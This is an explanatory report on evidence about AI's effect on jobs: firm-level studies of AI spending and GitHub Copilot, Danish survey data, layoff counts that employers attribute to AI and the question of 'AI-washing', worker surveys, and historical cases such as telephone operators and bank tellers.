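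### Firms that pay for AI

Spending records show when a firm started to use AI without relying on an executive's judgement. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) followed 21,559 US customers of Ramp from January 2021 to February 2026. It combined the firms' payments to AI companies with employment histories that Revelio Labs collects from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

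The study's best-known finding, that employment grew by 10% after adoption, applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month at first. Over the first two years, their headcount averaged 10.2% more than if they had grown like similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. By the same comparison, headcount at the other two-thirds was 0.6% lower, which is indistinguishable from no change.

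The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees before adoption, compared with 193 at the other adopters. About 95% of adopters' employees therefore worked at firms where Kharazian and colleagues found no effect on total employment.

Entry-level employment also rose at the firms that spent heavily on AI, by 12%, and the entry-level share of staff rose by about one percentage point. At the other firms that adopted AI, that share fell by half a percentage point.

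AI probably did not cause all of the growth at the heavy spenders. The estimated gain rises from 2% after three months to 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, although few firms had used AI for that long. A typical firm in this group initially spent about $900 a month on AI, and that spending alone seems unlikely to have led it to hire 15 more people. Young firms may buy AI tools and recruit staff at the same time, for instance after raising money from investors. Venture-capital firms had backed 34% of all adopters, compared with 10% of firms that never adopted.

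Kharazian and colleagues compared early adopters with later ones to make the two groups more alike, but this does not help if firms tend to adopt AI just as they start to expand. In three of the 11 months they checked before adoption, the heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison firms'. Among individual sectors, they found significant growth only in information, which includes software, internet and media firms.

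SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve study in which Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber found no evidence that adopting AI reduced firms' job postings. State of AI, a website that summarises such research, says they combined Census survey responses from about 1.2 million firms with job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Postings rose slightly one to three months after firms reported using AI. As with Ramp's customers, some of these firms may have adopted AI because they were about to expand. Total postings could also remain stable while firms shift from junior to senior jobs.

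In a 2025 study of US CVs and job postings, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters slowed their junior hiring but did not dismiss more people.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's results may differ from the Ramp study's partly because they identify adopters by job postings that ask for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, doubt that such postings are a good guide to the use of general tools like chatbots. A bank that recruits specialists to build AI into its systems would count as an adopter, but one that gives all its staff a chatbot might not.

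### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, and growing firms tend to adopt it first. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that this can badly distort comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. They studied 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. By mid-2025, 62% had bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that went on sale to large firms in January 2023.

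In 2021, before their purchases, these buyers hired unusually many people. Their hiring later fell back, but most of the recruits stayed. This largely explains both results of a simple comparison with the other firms before and after ChatGPT's release. The buyers' hiring of technical workers fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, which would suggest that AI reduces employment, but the number of technical workers they employed rose by 6.7%, which would suggest that AI increases it.

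Early adopters may also use AI differently from firms that adopt it later, so Brookings warns that findings from today's adopters may not apply to other firms.

Comparing a firm's headcount before and after it buys AI can miss jobs lost in anticipation of the purchase. Suppose a firm stops recruiting graduates in 2024 because it expects to buy AI software in 2025. The drop in recruitment becomes part of the pre-AI baseline, so if headcount then stays level after the purchase, AI appears to have had no effect.

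A firm that adopts AI can also grow by taking customers from its competitors. Suppose two accounting firms each serve 1,000 clients with 100 employees. Firm A adopts AI, which lets each employee serve 12.5 clients instead of 10. Firm A then lowers its fees, and 400 of Firm B's clients switch to it.

| | Clients before | Employees before | Clients after | Employees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, with AI | 1,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 112 |
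| Firm B, without AI | 1,000 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Both firms | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 172 |

Employment grows by 12% at Firm A and falls by 40% at Firm B, and together they employ 14% fewer people. Total employment would have stayed at 200 only if Firm A's lower fees had also attracted 350 clients who had not used an accountant before. A researcher who uses Firm B to estimate what would have happened without AI will still conclude that AI raised employment by 52 percentage points.

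The Ramp study could easily miss losses of this kind, because many competitors of its small, fast-growing firms are probably not Ramp customers. Industry-wide figures include both the firms that gain and the firms that lose. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* found a link in the United States between AI use, faster productivity growth and falling employment. The financial researcher Eric Basmajian calculated that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022.

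However, output per worker also rises when firms cut staff they never needed. These industries employ many technical workers, and hiring of such workers surged in 2021 and then fell back, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effects of AI from the effects of that surge ending.

### What happened when firms bought GitHub Copilot

Raymond, an economist at MIT, and Dillon, a researcher at GitHub's owner Microsoft, used the dates of contract reviews to get around the problem that firms choose when to adopt. In a large firm, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers usually have to approve new software. They already meet to review the firm's contract with GitHub, so that is a convenient time to consider Copilot. The firms had set their next review dates before Copilot went on sale, so a firm with an early review had an early chance to buy it, whatever its hiring plans.

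A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The reviewed firms also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month, a barely statistically significant difference. The number of people leaving did not clearly change.

The effect of Copilot itself should be larger than 7.6%, because most firms would have made the same decision about buying it without a review. If 20 firms in every 100 bought Copilot because of the review, and only they changed their hiring, their hiring must have fallen by roughly a third to lower the average by 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon's main estimate for these firms is a 29% fall in quarterly hiring. The margin of error runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the study is better evidence that hiring fell than of how much it fell.

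Hiring fell most for junior software engineers, by about 40% among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not clearly change, nor did hiring for junior technical jobs that involve less coding. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowers this share to 52%.

Firms also became more selective when hiring experienced software engineers. Late in the first year after a review, new recruits had graduated from college an average of 1.3 years earlier than recruits would have without the review, and more of them had a graduate degree. This adds to the puzzle of why employers hire fewer novices when AI often helps novices most.

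Reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, which suggests that the later drop wasn't caused by annual budget decisions that might coincide with reviews. Reviews after its launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would probably have reduced. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, so a shortage of suitable applicants is an unlikely explanation.

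Even a large fall in hiring changes total employment slowly. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% reduction in hiring means 16 fewer recruits in a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. Raymond and Dillon found a 1.6% decline in technical headcount, too small to distinguish from zero. A study of headcount alone over one year would probably have missed the fall in hiring.

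Technical hiring at the sampled firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Copilot explains only part of the decline. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of it to Copilot on their most cautious assumptions. The share rises to 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as those that bought Copilot because of a review. The average monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

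This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced junior hiring at particular firms, but it covers only large multinationals and one product, Copilot. Some of the people these firms did not hire may have found programming jobs at smaller firms, or other technical work. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot still mainly suggested code and answered questions. Coding agents can do much more of a junior programmer's job, but they could make software cheaper and lead firms to start more projects.

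### Workplaces in Denmark

Denmark is a useful check on the US results because its workers use generative AI about as much as Americans do, and its employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each person's hours and earnings up to December 2024.

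Chatbots had changed the way many of these people worked. About 43% said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% said their employer banned it. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff to use it, 28% of workers used one daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of these things.

About 17% of users at workplaces with such measures had taken on new tasks because of AI. For example, teachers had to detect homework written by chatbots, and some lawyers wrote their organisation's rules for using AI. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

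Chatbots had little effect on hours or pay. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the two groups' earnings changed afterwards and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They could also rule out an effect of that size on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even workers who said AI saved them more than an hour a day earned no more as a result.

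Rice and Guerrini (2026), economists at the Irish and European central banks, mention the cost of reorganising work and the delay before output responds as possible reasons why AI's help with single tasks does not show up in a firm's results.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish employees. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs by supplying knowledge they lacked. But people new to an occupation also have more to look up, so the job change may have led them to start using chatbots.

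Employment of young people fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. However, it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Young workers' share of employment was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an effect larger than about 0.33 points. These made up 43% of workplaces, so the most that adoption could have contributed is

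0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. The calculation leaves out employers that stopped hiring young people because they expected to use AI later. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this a possible cause, alongside general economic conditions.

The Danish results may be compatible with those for GitHub Copilot. Danish employers count as adopters if their staff say the employer encourages chatbot use, while the US firms generally bought a specialised tool for most of their technical workers. The Danish estimates for single occupations, including software development, are also imprecise.

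Slower hiring may be hard to see in the Danish figures. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out changes in monthly job creation and destruction only if they exceeded 0.5% of employment. Each month, the US firms in the Copilot study hired technical staff equal to about 2% of their technical workforce. At that rate, a one-fifth drop in hiring would be within the Danish margin of error.

### Britain, Finland and the European Union

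Studies from elsewhere in Europe mostly compare occupations rather than firms with and without AI. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, summarises two national studies with different results. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that reduced hiring lowered employment, mainly in junior positions. In Finland, Antti Kauhanen and two co-authors used records for the whole population and found only small, statistically insignificant differences in wages and employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

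Bagnoli and colleagues compared large firms in the United States and the European Union, using Revelio's employment histories from January 2021 to October 2025. Early-career employment fell in both regions after 2022, and fell further in jobs more exposed to AI. The declines were similar in size once the researchers removed changes that affected a whole firm. In the European Union, the decline in exposed jobs was linked more closely to entry-level groups, while in the United States it was concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations.

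Their exposure score is unusual because it relies on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, weighted by how much of the working day each task takes. Its correlation with the more common β score is 0.58. Journalists may write more about AI replacing workers in occupations where employers are already cutting jobs, which would make part of the link between exposure and job losses circular.

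### What differences between countries can show

Similar declines on both sides of the Atlantic fit other explanations just as well as they fit AI. Chatbots became available in both regions at about the same time, but employers there also went through the pandemic, allowed more remote work and faced higher interest rates from 2022.

If AI were the main cause, the decline should be larger where people use AI more. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that US workers are more likely than Europeans to use AI on the job. Bagnoli and colleagues found similar declines in both regions, which is slight evidence against AI as the main cause. It is not decisive, because large firms in the two regions may differ less in their use of AI than the two workforces do.

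A larger decline in junior hiring in the United States would not prove that AI was the cause. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the gap in AI use between countries to differences in the mix of workers and in how firms are managed, and both could affect junior hiring independently of AI. Employment law also matters, because employers who want fewer staff have more reason to stop recruiting where dismissing people is difficult. The same AI tool could therefore hurt young people's job prospects more in one country than in another.

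The Danish study compares workplaces under the same laws and interest rates, so it is better evidence about AI's effect on employment than any comparison between countries. This holds only for the tools that Danish employers were using by the end of 2024.

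## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and gave AI as the reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. From January through November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all cuts announced in that period and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

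Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that total announced job cuts fell by 41% over that period. Much of the fall comes from government, which announced mass cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025. Excluding government employers, announced cuts still fell by roughly 23%. AI's share has therefore grown both because employers blame it more often and because they announce fewer cuts for other reasons.

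### How Challenger counts job cuts

In its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives, without checking whether that reason is true. The report has 24 categories of reason, and the May figures add up exactly to the month's total, so each cut apparently goes under a single reason. If a manufacturer blames weak sales, a merger and AI for 1,000 cuts, all 1,000 probably go into one category. A separate category for "technological update (automation)" had only 1,353 cuts from January to May, compared with 87,714 for AI. Cuts at a firm that installs warehouse robots could fall into either category, depending on how the firm words its announcement.

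The number of cuts attributed to AI varies greatly over the year:

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to May 2026 | 87,714 | 22% |
| June and July 2026 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements can explain why the share of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell to 6% and then jumped to 28%. Firms' use of AI rose fairly steadily over these months, so it can't explain those swings.

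The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges at 1.6 million in October. The cuts attributed to AI in November equal about 1.3% of that total, and all the cuts Challenger counted that month equal less than 5%. Most employers that dismiss people never announce it publicly.

The two sources also differ in that the Bureau counts people who have already lost their jobs involuntarily, whereas Challenger counts planned cuts. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the Challenger report, partly because the report does not separate cuts due soon from later ones. Some of the planned cuts are early retirements or buyouts, and an employer can abandon a plan if business improves.

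### Procter & Gamble's plan

One company probably accounts for much of the November figure. On 19 November, the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble told investors that by 2030 it would cut 20% to 30% of the workforce that makes and ships its goods, and it named AI among the reasons.

P&G did not say how many jobs that would be. It has previously said that 52,000 people in 35 countries work in the affected areas, according to Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). A 30% cut would be 15,600 jobs. Challenger recorded 15,790 cuts in November in Ohio, where P&G is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger lists cuts by the place of the layoff or by the company's headquarters, so it seems to have counted the top of P&G's worldwide range as November cuts in Ohio.

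If Challenger counted all of those jobs under AI, P&G accounts for about three-quarters of the month's AI figure. Without P&G, the figure would be about 5,400, or 9% of the remaining cuts. If P&G spread its cuts evenly to the end of 2030, it would remove about 320 jobs a month, many of them outside the United States. That would shrink the original workforce by 7% to 8% a year, and P&G could achieve much of that by not replacing people who leave.

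It is also unclear how much of the plan is due to AI. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) concludes that automation and cost pressure both play a part. P&G wants to save up to $10 billion over four years, and it expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in the current financial year. *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (Morningstar, 2026) describes the cuts as part of a long-running programme to digitise and automate the supply chain. Much of the automation in factories and warehouses is probably machinery and conventional software, which P&G might have installed without recent advances in AI.

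Cost pressure and automation can also combine to cause job cuts. Higher freight and energy bills give a company a reason to automate sooner, and automation lets it cut more jobs than it otherwise could. If P&G would have cut 10% of these jobs anyway and automation allows it to cut 30%, automation accounts for two-thirds of the loss. A count that records only one reason for each cut can't show this split.

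### Why firms might exaggerate the role of AI

Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester uses the term "AI-washing" to mean either blaming AI for layoffs that a company makes for other reasons or cutting jobs in the hope of savings that AI has not yet delivered.

An executive who hired too many people in 2021 has a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story rather than bad news", according to a January report in Fortune (2026).

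Investors have not reliably rewarded such announcements, however. A *Financial Times* analysis, republished by The Irish Times (2026), found that fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced in the past year were followed by a rise in the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. The announcements may not have caused these poor returns, because many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already fallen over fears of competition from AI. Executives may also have hoped that investors would respond better than they did.

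Companies can mean different things when they link layoffs to AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team could do more with the tools Block was building, which implies that AI does some of the work. When the software company Atlassian cut 1,600 roles in March, it said the savings would fund more spending on AI. Atlassian's explanation could be true even if AI did none of the work of those 1,600 people.

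Job cuts made to pay for AI are poor evidence that AI can replace workers, although AI is still, in a sense, the cause. If Atlassian's AI products sell well, it may need to hire again, whereas a company whose software answers customers' questions does not need to rehire its support agents.

The kind of jobs a company cuts can suggest whether AI took over the work. Salesforce, which makes business software, cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025, and AI already handles some support enquiries without a person. Meta cut 1,000 jobs in January 2026 from its virtual-reality "metaverse" division, as it was moving money from that division to AI devices. It is much more plausible that AI took over the work at Salesforce than at Meta.

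Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told the *Financial Times* that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. He thinks many announced cuts are attempts to impress investors. He may underestimate automation in customer support, but his view fits most of the software companies.

Forrester's second kind of AI-washing is based on forecasts of savings from AI, which have often been too high. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of 2025 respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of 2026 respondents reported that it had. Expectations have still risen, with 39% now expecting a reduction in the coming year. If announced cuts rest on similar expectations, some may never happen, or employers may have to rehire.

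Employers' stated reasons look unreliable in other ways too. In 2025 they attributed more than 54,000 job cuts to AI and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that economists found this gap hard to believe. Tariffs would have immediately raised costs for a company that imports its parts, while AI was still new to most firms.

### Why firms might not mention AI

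Employers may say little about AI in official layoff notices. American companies planning a mass layoff generally have to notify the authorities in advance under the WARN Act. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and those that tick it must name the technology. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to The National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI.

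Employers may be more careful on an official form than in a press release, and AI may have had little to do with these layoffs. Or they may avoid ticking the box because it could bring unwelcome attention and a firm can nearly always find another reason. Zero out of 160 is so low that some reluctance seems likely, unless AI played no part in any of these layoffs. The result is also somewhat dated, since most of the notices came before March 2026, the first of five straight months in which employers cited AI more often than any other reason for job cuts.

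Concern about remaining staff may also discourage employers from blaming AI for layoffs. Quartz describes doing so as a serious risk to a company's reputation among employees, 40% of whom now worry about losing their jobs to AI, up from 28% in 2024. People who expect a tool to replace them have little reason to help their employer make it work. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, saying it wanted fewer layers of management. These cuts would not count as AI layoffs, even if AI played a part in the decision.

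A larger omission is jobs that employers never advertise. SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effects are more visible in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the *Financial Times* that the big layoff announcements are not very credible, but that AI has helped companies get away with hiring less than usual. The company that cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after introducing an AI agent would not appear in Challenger's figures.

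Challenger's AI figure could overstate or understate the number of jobs lost to AI. It includes cuts that AI did not cause and planned cuts that may never happen, but it leaves out vacancies left unfilled because of AI and AI-related layoffs that employers explain in some other way. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

### What workers say

Workers have less reason than executives to please investors. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Jeffrey Dixon describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the polling company YouGov ran for him from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had gained a promotion or advancement that they connected with AI. Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losing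 a job.

In a blog post, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, SmarterArticles (2026) calculates that 3% of workers is about 4.9 million people, or between 3.4 and 6.5 million after allowing for sampling error. Employers have attributed only 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, so even the low end is about 16 times their figure. Many employers may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so, but a gap this wide suggests that many workers also blame AI for job losses it did not cause.

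The estimate is based on only about 38 people. In an online survey, a few careless answers can distort the result substantially when the true share is small. If one respondent in 30 picked at random from "yes", "no" and "not sure", their answers would account for about one of the three percentage points.

The 3% and 6% figures don't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed because, as Dixon points out, nobody in the survey was out of work. If AI had cost 100 people their jobs and 40 were still unemployed, the survey could reach only the other 60, but it could reach everyone now working in a job that AI created. It also misses graduates who never got a first job, and a graduate who later found other work would truthfully answer that they had not lost a job to AI. The 6% may also be too high. It implies almost ten million new jobs, many more than one would expect in roles like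 Dixon's examples, AI data labeller and AI compliance specialist. Some respondents probably counted ordinary jobs that now involve AI.

Dixon says it is difficult for workers to know whether AI is to blame, and results from other surveys vary widely with the question asked. SmarterArticles reports that in a Gallup survey from February 2026, only 1% of workers who had been through a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason. In a July survey by ResumeGenius, 53% of laid-off workers believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* found in 2025 that 13% of people who had recently lost a job thought AI had played a part, although it surveyed only 139 of them.

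Workers who already expect AI to replace them may be more likely to blame it if they lose their jobs. The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026).

Workers know things that their employers leave out of press releases, such as whether software had begun to do their tasks. A strategist who lost her job at the software company Oracle told the *Financial Times* that managers had pressed staff to use AI, and that she believed the staff were training their replacement. But the newspaper linked Oracle's 21,000 job cuts to its increased investment in AI. She could see how the tools affected her work, but she probably couldn't tell whether Oracle cut her job because the tools could do it or because the company needed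 the money for AI investment.

AI can cause job losses without visibly taking over anyone's job. For example, a firm might dismiss one of its ten accountants because a tool saves each of them a tenth of their time. The person dismissed may never have used the tool. Staff at a competitor that loses clients to this firm would see only a fall in demand.

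## What earlier technologies did to employment

Four years of data can show only the beginning of AI's effect on jobs, so optimists and pessimists both look to older technologies whose effects have had time to play out. People who expect employment to hold up usually argue as follows:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, destroyed many jobs.
2. Total employment grew anyway.
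3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter for employment.
4. Total employment will therefore hold up this time too.

SIEPR considers history the strongest argument for treating AI as a normal technology. Few people dispute that earlier technologies destroyed jobs. Total employment still grew, but a country with more people usually has more jobs. The total matters less than whether displaced workers found other jobs, how long that took and what the new jobs paid.

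### Britain's industrial revolution

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, writes that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. With each yard taking only 2% of the labour it used to, that number could rise only if customers bought more than 50 times as much cloth, which they did because it became so much cheaper. But the factory jobs did not always go to the hand weavers, many of whom lost their trade.

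Pay was slow to benefit. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker in Britain with average wages, adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by the time wages began to catch up. Allen argues that the new machines made capital more profitable, so a larger share of income went to its owners. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half by the middle of the 19th. The owners reinvested much of their profit, and once the economy had enough machinery to make full use of the new methods, wages rose along with output.

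Other economic historians disagree. Allen notes that Gregory Clark thinks workers did much better than these figures suggest. Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of income changed little, so on his account machinery did not shift income from workers to owners. Both findings can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver's output doubles, the price of cloth halves, and the weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same. The mill's revenue is unchanged, so the weaver receives the same share of it but can buy no more bread than before.

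Another explanation for the delay, from Bessen, is that factory wages stagnated until technical skills and training became standardised. Whichever explanation is right, employment can hold up for decades while most workers gain little from a new technology.

### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Owners had built their factories around a central steam engine, which turned overhead shafts that drove each machine through a belt. Many first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the work. That often required a new building and managers who knew how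 to run it, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David pointed to this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had remarked three years earlier that "you can see the computer age everywhere but the productivity statistics". SIEPR explains that firms bought many personal computers in the 1980s but also had to buy software, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Measurable returns did not appear until the late 1990s. Productivity can fall at first, because staff spend time on the reorganisation instead of production.

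Delays like these give workers time to adjust, but they also make the early years a poor guide to the later ones. Nobody could have detected electricity's effect on factory jobs four years after Edison's power station opened, so the lack of large job losses four years after ChatGPT's release is only weak evidence about the next 20 years.

### Telephone operators

In the early 20th century, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job in 1920. Dial telephones and mechanical switches then let callers connect local calls themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied more than 2,800 US cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial by 1940. The changeover usually took a few minutes and covered the whole city. Afterwards, the number of young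 operators was 50% to 80% lower.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who lost these jobs from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers linked the records using family trees from a genealogy website. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

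Ten years later, women who had been operators over the age of 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to have a job if their city had switched. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among former operators of all ages who still worked, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5% less. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators at the time and found that 51 had a job a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

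Women who reached working age after the switch did better. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women who were suddenly available. Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain the new jobs, because AT&T, which ran most of the network, usually raised its prices after the switch.

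The estimate for these later entrants is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall in employment of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, so it is possible that nothing replaced the lost operator jobs. The recovery also depended on local conditions. Young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

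Economists often cite bank tellers as workers who survived automation. Banks installed cash machines rapidly from the 1970s, and by 2000 the United States had 1,135 of them per million people, according to Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Bessen reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Relative to 1988, the number of tellers in urban branches should then have been

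(13 / 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

These figures imply a fall of about 7% in teller jobs, so the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs. Bessen finds that the number of teller jobs nationwide did not fall as cash machines spread. The machines were only part of the reason, because deregulation in the same years also encouraged banks to open branches.

The number of tellers has since fallen by 44%, from 607,960 in May 2007 to 339,200 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* (2007) and its *Tellers* page, updated in August 2026. The Bureau projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. Oks attributes the decline to smartphones, because customers who can pay in a cheque by photographing it have little reason to visit a branch. Rajesh Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, find that the number of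 US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000. They too link the closures to mobile banking, which younger and better-educated customers adopted first.

Oks draws a general lesson from the difference between cash machines and mobile banking. Cash machines took over some of the tasks in a branch, and people still had to do the rest. Mobile banking made the branch itself unnecessary for many customers, so the remaining tasks disappeared too. AI could affect customer support either way. Software that drafts replies for an agent is like a cash machine, while software that corrects a billing error before the customer calls is more like mobile banking. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". Even if that is right, the tellers' experience suggests that such a phase can end.

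Most of the decline probably did not require layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, less than the Bureau's counts since 2007 suggest, while job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds. As with AI, first-time job seekers were more likely to notice the change than people already employed.

### Work that did not exist in 1940

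Displaced workers and their children often found jobs in occupations that the new technology had not touched, or that had barely existed before. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 60% of US workers in 2018 were in job titles added to the Census Bureau's index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The Bureau updates the index every decade as people report new titles. It added "airplane designer" in the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

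The 60% is approximate, because the Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assume that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If an occupation has 100,000 workers and 30 of its 50 titles are new, they count 60,000 people as doing new work. The estimate would be too high if new titles have fewer workers than old ones, as they may, at least at first. Many new titles describe a speciality within an old trade. An electrician who installs solar panels counts as doing new work, but might have been an electrician anyway.

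Only some new technologies led to new work. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. For example, a letter-sorting machine automates the work of mail handlers, while a better solar cell creates work for solar electricians. Employment grew in occupations linked to augmentation patents and shrank in those linked to automation patents. Only the augmentation patents led to new job titles.

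Automation also seems to have reduced employment more since 1980 than in the four decades before, while the benefit from augmentation has not grown. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to settle this. If this pattern is real, the balance between lost and new jobs was already getting worse before generative AI, and the long-run average makes the decades since 1980 look better than they were.

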